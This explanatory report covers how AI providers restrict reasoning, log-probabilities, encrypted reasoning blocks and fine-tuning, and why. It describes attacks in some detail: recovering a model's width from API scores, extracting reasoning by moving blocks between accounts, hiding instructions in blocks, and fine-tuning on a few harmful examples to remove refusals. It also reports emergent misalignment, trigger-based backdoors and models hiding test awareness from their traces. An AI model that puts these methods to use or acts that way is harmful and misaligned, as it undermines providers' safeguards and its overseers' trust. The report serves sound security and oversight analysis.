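Turning reasoning off also makes answers faster and cheaper, which helps both honest businesses and spammers. It may weaken refusals if the model has learned to check requests against safety rules while it reasons.

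Providers are removing the option to turn reasoning off, starting with their strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-5.6 let customers turn reasoning off, even in its flagship version. GPT-6 Sol still allows this, but its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, does not, and neither does GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 allows it at all but the highest effort levels, whereas Opus 5.5 always reasons. Gemini 4 returns an error even when customers set reasoning to "minimal".

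Prompts are an unreliable substitute for a control that turns reasoning off. Anthropic found that an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from reasoning, but did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Researchers can still lower the effort level and compare results, but this only reduces the reasoning, and they won't always know by how much.

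For OpenAI's current models, *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the family, can therefore offer all three when reasoning is off, while GPT-6 Astra offers none. As a result, overseers have the best tools for examining the models that are least likely to be dangerous. Even Luna's scores describe only its behaviour without reasoning, which may differ from what customers see when reasoning is on.

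### Log-probabilities and scoring supplied text

Researchers can use log-probabilities to check whether a model's confidence is justified, as well as to measure rare answers efficiently. A model that gives its answers an average probability of 90% but gets only 70% right is overconfident, and a researcher can measure that gap by running a test once. Small shifts in log-probabilities can also reveal that a provider has changed the model.

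The same scores help people who want to get past the model's refusals or copy the model. A refusal reads much the same whether or not the model came close to complying, but the scores differ, so an attacker can use them to see which changes to a prompt are working. The scores also make distillation more efficient, since a list of likely next tokens with their probabilities teaches the copy more than the single token the model picked.

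Most interfaces that return log-probabilities do so only for text the model has just written, sometimes with a short list of alternatives. Scoring an answer that the researcher supplies is a separate feature. OpenAI's raw completion endpoint could do this by returning the supplied text with its log-probabilities. With prefill, a researcher could do the same more slowly by supplying the answer one token at a time and looking for the next token in the list of alternatives. With both gone, researchers have no practical way to score an answer the model seldom writes.

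An endpoint that scores supplied text could be misused to expose personal information, because an unusually high score for a private document suggests that the model saw it in training. A writer who suspects that a company trained on their book without permission would want to run the same test.

Access to log-probabilities can also disappear with little notice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted an error message that log-probabilities are not supported with reasoning models, but found that GPT-5.1 still returned some. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, older non-reasoning models that return log-probabilities, on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice for those older two, although its general minimum for widely available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less.

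Google's customers have described more sudden changes. One user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* wrote that logprobs requests to Gemini 3 and 3.1 had worked until that day, and another then reported losing logprobs on Gemini 2.5 as well. *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* contains a similar report about Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are individual reports, and some of the faults may have been temporary, but they show the risk of basing a long study on a score that the provider can suddenly switch off.

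### How scores revealed the width of a model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known use of scores to extract information about a model. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, worked out part of the structure of commercial models using only their APIs.

Before a model picks a token, it condenses the text so far into a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. It then multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary and d columns. The result is a list of l scores:

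z = Wh

The vocabulary size l is much larger than the hidden vector's length d. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has l = 32,000 and d = 4,096. Every list of scores is a combination of the d columns of W, so the lists can vary in at most d independent directions no matter how many prompts an outsider sends, and the outsider can find d by counting those directions.

A toy model with five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows how this works. The table gives its scores for three prompts:

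| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (-1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | -1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (1, -1) | -1 | 2 | -4 |
| E | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 1 |

An outsider sees only the three columns of scores. Each contains five numbers, but the scores for prompt 3 are exactly twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2, so the third prompt adds no new direction. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, detects this automatically. It returns one number, called a singular value, for each possible direction, and that number is zero if the data do not extend in that direction. Here the singular values are about 10.4, 5.8 and 0. Two are above zero, so d = 2, and a fourth or fifth prompt would only add more zeros.

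In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into very small numbers, so the team looked for a sharp drop instead. They first tried the method on six open models whose dimensions they could check. It was correct or off by one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and the team then found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial APIs returned log-probabilities for only a handful of the most likely tokens. Some also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, up to 300 of them at OpenAI. By combining the two features, researchers could recover scores for tokens that the API would not otherwise have listed. Log-probabilities differ from the raw scores by one constant per prompt, which an outsider can cancel by comparing tokens. Each feature had ordinary uses, so a provider reviewing them one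 at a time could easily have missed the leak.

Carlini and colleagues recovered all of W for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and confirmed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost under $2,000. The recovered matrices are equivalent to the originals but not identical, because scores alone can't show which coordinates the model uses internally.

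The team extracted the final layers of OpenAI's models with the company's approval, and deleted the data after OpenAI helped confirm the results. The team also told the other companies it knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. One way to do that is to apply the bias only after calculating the scores that customers see, so that the bias can't change which tokens appear in the short list.

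The attack took only one layer, a small part of each model. The corresponding layer in LLaMA 7B holds about 131 million parameters, or 2% of the model, and in LLaMA 65B the share is about 0.4%. This layer alone is not enough to run a copy of the model. However, a competitor could learn the model's width from it, which often goes with total size, and the team worried that later methods might recover more.

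The result is also useful to overseers. Providers seldom publish the size of their models, and here outsiders established one such fact without relying on the company's word. A regulator could have used the same calculation to check a provider's statement about its model's dimensions, but the fix that protected the trade secret also prevented that check.

### Which controls could return for vetted accounts

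Anthropic and Google already relax content filters for some vetted customers, but they give those customers almost none of these controls back. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves for verified organisations, has the same restrictions on prefill, sampling, forced tool calls and reasoning as the public Fable 5.2. Google tells approved cybersecurity customers to remove the same settings from requests to special versions of Gemini 4. Mythos 5.1 did let customers edit earlier messages and still send back the model's later reasoning, which Fable 5.1 could reject, but Mythos 5.2 rejects it too.

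This suggests that simpler engineering, better answers and protection against copying are likelier main reasons for the restrictions than preventing misuse, since a provider that trusts an organisation with advanced cybersecurity help could presumably trust it with a temperature setting. It also means the vetting needed to restore some controls already exists.

Scoring text that users supply would be the most useful feature to restore, and a provider could limit the risk of extraction with a quota. To find a hidden dimension of 4,096 by the method above, an outsider needs scores for more than 4,096 tokens on each of more than 4,096 prompts, or about 17 million scores. At 10,000 scores a day, that would take over four years. A researcher who wants the total score of ten possible answers to each of 500 prompts needs only 5,000 scores. The provider could leave out logit bias and round each total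 to one decimal place, which would change an estimated probability by about 5% at most. That is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

Temperature control carries little extra risk, so providers could restore it with few conditions. A provider that doesn't want to support it could at least publish its sampling settings and the date of each change. Prefill needs more care, so providers could offer it to vetted researchers with the output classifiers and logging left on. Anyone who needs the classifiers off would need a separate agreement. Reasoning could be harder to switch off in a model that has always used it, and tests with it off might reveal little about normal use.

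Vetting also has drawbacks. A stolen research login would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, and the provider would decide which of its critics could make measurements. Findings made with extra controls also need careful labels, because ordinary customers cannot trigger a failure that appears only after a prefill.

Access to base models is the hardest to restore, because a model without refusal training can give harmful answers even when the researcher's purpose is sound. For retired base models such as davinci-002, OpenAI could publish the weights or keep a copy running for approved researchers. Otherwise nobody outside the company can repeat the published experiments on them.

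## Deciding how much of the model's reasoning to show

The strongest models of late 2026 always reason before they answer, and the provider decides how much of that reasoning the customer can read. The provider can return the full trace, a summary, an encrypted block that only it can read, or nothing.

| What the customer gets | What the customer can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Read the model's stated reasons, catch mistakes early, check the token count | Competitors can train on it, and it may contain details that the model kept out of its answer |
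| Summary | Follow the main steps | It can omit the detail that matters, and competitors can train on it too |
| Encrypted block | Send it back so that the model can use its earlier reasoning | The customer cannot read it, and it may hold private data |
| Nothing | Judge the answer alone | The provider has to store the trace itself or have the model reason afresh each time |

Suppose the law firm's agent emails a contract summary to the wrong person. The full trace might contain the line "Two people here are called Lee, so I'll try the first one." A summary of the trace might report only that the model found the recipient and sent the email. Both are accurate, but the firm needs the full trace to know what to fix. With only an encrypted block, the firm can see that the wrong Lee got the email but has to guess why.

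*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replaced plain-text reasoning with encrypted blocks, sometimes with a summary. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can still read its full reasoning.

### How an encrypted block travels

A model keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation each time. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to work out its plan again whenever it stopped to use a tool. Encrypted blocks avoid this:

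1. The firm's software sends the system prompt, the list of tools and the request to summarise a contract.
2. The model reasons about the task and asks to open the contract. The provider encrypts the reasoning and returns it as a block, together with the tool call.
3. The firm's software opens the contract and sends everything back: the system prompt, the tools, the request, the block, the tool call and the contract's text.
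4. The provider checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and puts the reasoning back into the text that the model reads.
5. The model continues from there, and its next piece of reasoning comes back as a second block.

After twenty tool calls, the firm may hold twenty blocks that it cannot read.

Panfilov and colleagues give three reasons for this design. The first is confidentiality, which keeps competitors from reading the reasoning and training on it. The second is integrity. Each block carries an authentication tag, a short code that the provider calculates from the contents with a secret key. Changing a single character makes the provider's check of the tag fail, so a customer cannot rewrite the reasoning to steer the model. The third is that customers store the blocks themselves, so the provider doesn't have to keep the reasoning of every open conversation, which suits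 customers with a zero data retention contract.

### Blocks that worked in the wrong place

The tag proved that a block was genuine, but not that it belonged to the conversation it arrived in. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that providers accepted blocks from other sessions and other customers' accounts, and often let one model read blocks another had written. Each provider appeared to use a single key for all its blocks. Every Gemini model tested could read the others' reasoning. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models could read reasoning from one another and from older models. Anthropic's models could also read one another's reasoning, except that only Fable 5 could read blocks from Fable 5.

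Providers train their strongest models not to reveal their reasoning, but their cheaper models often have weaker defences. Because these cheaper models could read a strong model's reasoning block, an outsider could get one of them to reveal the reasoning without overcoming the strong model's defences. More testing of the strongest model would not have fixed this, because the fault was that the company's other models could read the block. Anthropic's exception for Fable 5 shows that a provider could prevent this for a particular model.

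The researchers could not compare the recovered text with the original reasoning, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported for 120 programming problems. The two matched closely for most problems, and the recovered text was more detailed than the official summaries.

Other people were already exploiting the weakness. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI spotted a campaign, involving thousands of users, to obtain encrypted reasoning in plain text by moving it between conversations. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption. They didn't need to, because OpenAI's own service decrypted the blocks for them. The company linked part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but published no technical evidence for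 this.

The same weakness exposed customers' private data. Developers often publish transcripts of their agents' work with the encrypted blocks still inside. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 of these blocks and recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials from them. The items from real user sessions included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal emails.

That is about one item for every 570 blocks, but a single working password can be enough to break into a system. The owners could not see these items to remove them, so someone might delete every visible password from a transcript and still publish one inside a block. Some of the personal data came from the model's stored memory and had never appeared in the user's input. Developers should therefore delete the blocks before they share a transcript. If they have already shared one, they should replace any credentials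 the agent could have seen.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes contained dangerous information even when the model's visible answer refused the request. Attackers could also hide instructions to an agent inside a block, where a person reviewing the transcript would not see them. Encryption makes both problems harder for customers to notice.

### Tying each block to its conversation

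According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, people had obtained Claude's reasoning by editing the conversation that came before a block of that reasoning. Under Anthropic's fix, also called "preserved thinking", the API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if any of them have changed.

The check applies to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation abuse among them.

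Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead of returning an error. The response lists the dropped blocks, but the model answers without seeing the reasoning in them. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap, because it can greatly increase the number of tokens the model produces.

The check also affects software that edits conversations for legitimate reasons. The law firm might save money by replacing a long contract with a short summary once the agent has read it, but this edit now invalidates every later block. Anthropic offers a feature for summarising old messages and another for adding or removing tools without rewriting the conversation. These solve the practical problem, but they make customers more dependent on Anthropic's software. The check also rules out some experiments that change a model's earlier context.

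A separate check on Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 limits each block to the account that created it and linked accounts, such as others in the same organisation. The API drops blocks from any other account and continues without an error. This helps protect people who have published a transcript, although Anthropic's list of models with this check does not include Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

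*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes similar changes OpenAI made in GPT-6.2. The API ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards any reasoning that follows an edited message. It also stops older, less protected models from reading newer models' reasoning. Developers who shorten tool results or change settings partway through a conversation may pay more, wait longer and get worse answers. OpenAI advises them to add to the conversation without rewriting it, or to shorten it with OpenAI's own feature.

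The main difference for customers is that OpenAI discards the reasoning automatically, while Anthropic returns an error unless the developer has chosen otherwise. An error interrupts the work, but it is harder to overlook. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning mid-task may behave differently, so someone comparing two runs needs to know about the loss.

### How far the defences reduce copying

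Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI measured its progress with a test in which six AI models tried to extract reasoning, changing their approach in response to the target's answers. They had only the information that an outside user would have. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates:

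| What the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these rates, 10,000 attempts to extract earlier reasoning would succeed about 5,400 times against the older system and 20 times against the newer one. The comparison does not show how much of the drop came from tying blocks to conversations, because OpenAI also changed the model, trained it to refuse such attempts, and added classifiers to screen requests, answers and the text the model sends to tools. Anthropic's figure describes real campaigns, but presumably covers only the extraction that Anthropic knows about.

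The defences sometimes block honest customers' requests too. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and it charges for blocked requests. A customer who sends a million legitimate requests could therefore have up to about 1,000 of them blocked and still pay for them. OpenAI did not publish an equivalent figure.

Even perfect protection of the traces would not prevent distillation, since competitors can still train on answers and summaries. OpenAI tested how much difference the full trace makes. It had a model of GPT-6 Astra's class do programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, then trained two copies of a weaker student model on the results. One learned from the summaries that customers see and the other from the full traces. After a small amount of reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers), both took two cybersecurity tests:

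| Student learned from | ExploitBench, large reasoning budget | SEC-bench Pro, large reasoning budget | ExploitBench, small reasoning budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 26.2% | 30.6% | 18.0% |
| Full traces | 36.0% | 38.4% | 13.6% |

The large reasoning budget was about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count, and the small one about 16,000. With the large budget, the student that had learned from full traces did clearly better, but with the small one it did worse on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits the transfer of dangerous skills, and it plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods.

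Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) show in *CoT-Proxy* how much a competitor can learn from a model without seeing its reasoning. They trained small models on a stronger model's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. When they later let the small models reason, the models reasoned in their own style but acted more like their teacher. With Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 7% to 18% on AppWorld, a test of tasks across simulated apps. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%.

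The method also worked on a closed model. The team trained Qwen3-4B on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the reasoning summaries that its API returned. On AppWorld, the small model's success rate rose from 7% to 48%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it went from 3% to 28%.

Hiding the full trace therefore makes distillation less effective but does not stop it. These results also give providers a reason to shorten their summaries or stop offering them, which would leave customers with even less to read.

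### What customers lose

O'Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them to trace what an agent did. He accepts that reasoning traces are not always reliable, but says they often give the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If the customer cannot see that sign, the agent may run longer and do more damage before anyone stops it.

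Tool calls remain visible, and they are enough to catch many mistakes. The law firm can require approval for any email to an address outside the firm, whatever the agent's reasons for sending it. The reasoning trace matters more when an action looks normal but the reason for it is wrong. An agent might make the same tool call to approve an invoice because it checked the amount against the order or because the supplier's file contained a note telling it to approve everything.

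Customers can ask the model to explain itself afterwards, but the explanation is new text and may not match the original reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. A plausible reconstruction can be useful for training a model even if it is wrong about how the first model reached its answer, but someone investigating a mistaken payment needs the actual reasons.

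Customers also have to trust the provider's count of the hidden reasoning they are billed for. If a firm spends $500,000 a year on reasoning and the count is 10% too high, the firm overpays by about $45,000. The length of an encrypted block gives a rough idea of how much text it contains, unless the provider pads or compresses it. As of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its encryption, so customers could not know whether theirs did either.

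Panfilov and colleagues assumed that the reported token counts were correct and used them to check the text of the traces they recovered, but the close match also suggests that the providers were counting properly. Providers have since made extraction much harder, so outsiders can no longer check the counts this way.

### The providers' reply

Providers answer that they cannot show traces to honest customers without also showing them to competitors who pose as customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation from reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of the problem. A copied model may gain the original's skill at finding software flaws without its safeguards against misuse. A trace may also reveal dangerous details that the model refused to give in its answer.

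Hiding traces from customers may also keep them more useful to the provider's safety staff. If customers could read the traces, the provider would have a reason to train the model to make them look polite and tidy. That training could remove the signs of trouble that safety staff read traces to find.

These arguments support withholding large numbers of traces from anonymous accounts, but they are less convincing when an identified customer wants to read a few traces from its own agent after something has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a copied model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains. Since distillation takes many traces and an investigation may need only one, a provider could allow some reading without giving away much of value, although it would have to stop people from combining the allowances of many accounts.

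### What even a full trace leaves out

A full trace would not answer every question about an agent's reasons, because a model can use information without writing it down. In Claude Mythos Preview, for example, signs of test awareness appeared far more often in the model's activations than in its trace.

A model might also choose what to write in its reasoning trace. A model that cannot control its trace would have difficulty keeping a plan out of it. OpenAI measured this control by testing how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as leaving out the spaces between words. In the open-weight models it tested, control weakened as the reasoning grew longer and as the models received more reinforcement learning. During the training of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, the control score fell more than tenfold. Telling models they were being monitored raised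 their control only slightly.

But control increased with model size, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger models that providers now sell. They also do not show how much a model leaves out of its trace unprompted, because they only concern what it can do when asked to change the trace.

Traces are therefore better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If the trace includes a guess about which Lee to email, the firm has a good lead, but the agent may have guessed even if the trace has no sign of it. A provider that offers traces as proof of a model's good intentions claims too much, but this is no reason to withhold them from investigators.

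### Showing traces to some people

Some outside evaluators, such as METR, already have agreements that let them read raw reasoning traces. But they usually study the model in general and may never see the session in which a particular customer's agent failed.

For those cases, a provider could let verified customers read a limited number of their own traces on its website, without bulk downloads. Twenty sessions a month would cover most investigations at a small firm but be of little use to someone training another model on the traces. People could still copy the text or take screenshots, so the limit on quantity matters more than the block on downloads. The provider would also need to screen the traces for dangerous details and mark anything it removed.

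Customers with thousands of sessions could instead write a question, such as "Did the agent guess who should receive the email?", and have the provider's software answer it from each session's trace. The software would return a yes or no, with perhaps one sentence of supporting text. These answers would give competitors little to train on, but customers would have to rely on the software to read the traces correctly. They could test it by planting a few errors in practice sessions and checking whether it found them.

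An independent auditor could check the token counts by comparing the traces with the bills for a random sample of requests. The auditor would not need to show the traces to anyone, and one audit could cover many customers.

Encrypted blocks could also serve as evidence after an accident. If a court or regulator needed to know why an agent had made a payment, the customer could supply its copy of the block and the provider could decrypt it for an investigator. The authentication tag would show whether anyone had changed the block, and the provider could not secretly replace it because the customer already has a copy.

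The investigator would still have to confirm that the provider had reported the block's contents accurately. The simplest way would be to decrypt the block with the provider's key, but if one key decrypts every block, handing it over would expose all the other customers' blocks. A provider that wanted its blocks to be usable as evidence would need a separate key for each customer or session, and would have to keep old keys for as long as investigators might need them.

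## Offering, restricting or closing a fine-tuning endpoint

Fine-tuning changes the model itself and so affects every later answer, whereas temperature and prefill affect one answer at a time. OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning endpoint in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. Before OpenAI began closing the endpoint in 2026, outsiders used it to remove models' safeguards and to discover a kind of misbehaviour that surprised safety researchers.

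### The steps of a fine-tuning job

To train a model to write in its house style, the law firm starts with a file of contracts and approved summaries. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the file needs at least 10 examples, and 50 good ones are a sensible start. Once the firm uploads the file, the provider can read all of it.

Software then screens the data. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud, checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds too much, the job fails and the customer is told which categories were responsible. Customers cannot change the thresholds, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Screening sometimes blocks legitimate work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user whose file had been rejected insisted that it was clean and complained that OpenAI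 had never explained what triggers a block. A law firm whose contracts cover arms sales might also have its data rejected.

Next comes training. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the usual shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large matrix W in the model alone and adds the product of two narrow ones:

W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The firm's "private copy" can therefore be a small add-on to a model that the provider shares among many customers. The firm chooses the number of passes through the data, the number of examples per update, and a multiplier on the size of each update. It can see the error fall during training but not the weights or the gradients.

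OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and refuses to serve it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and records only whether customers may deploy it. The record contains no score, so a regulator could not later use it to learn how narrowly an approved model had passed. OpenAI's results can also change between runs. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals , previously passed on exactly same dataset*, a customer reported that a dataset had passed and then failed with the same settings, and a reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem.

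If the model passes, the firm calls it like any other model, and the provider can still filter and log the requests or withdraw the model.

| Step | What the customer chooses or sees | What the provider can inspect | What the customer cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The training examples | Every example | What the provider's staff or software make of them |
| Screening | Pass or fail, sometimes the categories that failed | The result for each example | The screening model and the examples that tipped the decision |
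| Training | Passes, batch size, size of updates; average error and accuracy | Weights, gradients and every intermediate version | Weights, gradients and the internal state of the optimiser, which turns gradients into updates |
| Safety test | Whether the model passed and which categories failed | The test questions and the model's answers | The full test |
| Serving | Its own requests and the answers | Requests, answers and classifier results | Weights and the workings of the filters |

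### Who sets the training objective

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the model is from doing what the trainer wants. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the loss for one example is

L = -Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_(t-1)),

where x is the contract, y_t is the t-th token of the approved summary and p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to 0.7. The provider fixes the formula, and the customer supplies only the text that goes into it. Microsoft lets customers give each of the assistant's messages a weight of 0 or 1, so a customer can leave a message out of training, but cannot enter a negative weight to train the model away from it.

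Providers also sell direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer writes a grader to score each answer. The grader can be a program or a set of instructions for another model. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform draws several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The customer chooses what to reward, but OpenAI decides how the reward changes the model. OpenAI warns that this method cannot help a model that never succeeds at the task, because it produces no successful answers to reward.

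Some research needs a different loss, such as one that teaches a model one bad habit and penalises any other change in its behaviour, to test whether the habit can exist by itself. Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, allows this for open-weight models. It launched in October 2025 and opened to everyone that December. Customers write their own training loop and decide when to compute gradients, update the weights and sample from the resulting model.

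A custom loss does not require the customer to hold the model. The provider can run it on the training text and send back the log-probability of each token. The customer's computer works out the loss, and how much it would change with each of those log-probabilities, and returns these numbers. The provider then completes the calculation with the chain rule:

∂L/∂θ = Σ_t (∂L/∂log p_t) × (∂log p_t/∂θ)

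Here θ stands for the weights. The customer supplies the first factor in each term and the provider computes the second, so neither the weights nor the gradients have to leave the provider's machines. A company with a closed model could offer the same thing. Screening the data would be harder, because the same text can train a model towards a behaviour or away from it depending on the numbers supplied with it. The company would also expose log-probabilities, which carry an extraction risk.

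OpenAI and Microsoft let customers fine-tune closed models only through preset methods. Nova Forge allows deeper customization by letting companies start from earlier stages in the training of Amazon's Nova models and mix in their own data. According to VentureBeat, Reddit used it to build a moderation model, but it works only with Nova models.

### How little data weakened refusals

The first widely cited warning was *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's endpoint and fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. They counted an answer as harmful only if it received the worst score.

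Fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 50%. Fine-tuning the OpenAI model cost $0.20, according to a policy brief on the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). The fine-tuned model also helped with kinds of request absent from the ten examples. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed a general restraint and exposed abilities the model already had. Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples that content filters did not flag had a similar effect.

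Training on harmless data also weakened the models' safeguards, though much less. After training on Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers rose from about 5% to about a third. An honest customer can end up with a less careful model without noticing. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites later work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to weaken safeguards the most. Contract summaries are often full of bullet points, so the law firm should repeat its own safety tests after training, even though it doesn't want to change the model's refusals.

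These figures are for models from 2023 and are weak evidence of how often such an attempt would get past today's checks. But they show that a minimum file size offers no protection. Microsoft tells customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses, which may well be true of house style, but ten were enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking training examples or requests one at a time cannot catch every misuse, even in principle. A provider can instead examine the whole fine-tuning job. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an AI agent that does this by studying the training data and comparing the model before and after training. With the best set of tools, the agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1%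 of harmless ones. Some of the jobs it caught had passed both content moderation and a safety test, but it struggled when harmless data had slightly weakened a model by accident.

Whether that is good enough depends on how many jobs are malicious. If 10 in 10,000 are, the agent would catch about six of them. It would also flag about 100 harmless jobs, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. A provider could not cancel jobs on that evidence alone, but it could have a person review the 106 flagged jobs.

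### A discovery made through the public endpoint

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the most important finding made through a fine-tuning endpoint, one unrelated to removing refusals. Betley, Tan and colleagues, most of them outside the large AI companies, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, using OpenAI's default settings and a single pass through the data. In each example, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples mentions harming anyone.

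The resulting models wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, but they also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. Some said that AI should enslave people when asked for their philosophical thoughts about humans and AI, and some suggested dangerous things when asked what to do about boredom. On eight questions the researchers had selected, the models gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Most answers were still normal, so someone chatting briefly with one of these models could easily have noticed nothing wrong.

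The controls are what make the result informative, and each one was another training job or a variation on one:

| What the researchers trained GPT-4o on | Result on the selected questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | About 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code for the same kind of request | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Almost none |
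| Mostly harmless chats, plus some compliance with harmful requests | Few, though the model accepted many more harmful requests |
| Insecure code only when a trigger phrase appears, secure code otherwise | About 50% with the trigger, below 0.1% without it |

The security-class version contained essentially the same flawed code, so the code alone did not cause the change, and the apparent intention behind it mattered. Unlike the compliant model, the insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests, which distinguishes this effect from the one Qi and colleagues had found. Models trained on 500 different examples, repeated to give the same amount of training, misbehaved much less than those trained on 6,000. The trigger experiment produced a backdoor.

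Several groups have since reproduced the effect. Betley's team reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers in about half of cases. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it in open-weight models from three families, including a model with only half a billion parameters, by training them on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Up to 40% of those models' answers were misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, traced the behaviour in GPT-4o to activation patterns resembling a "toxic persona" and reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it.

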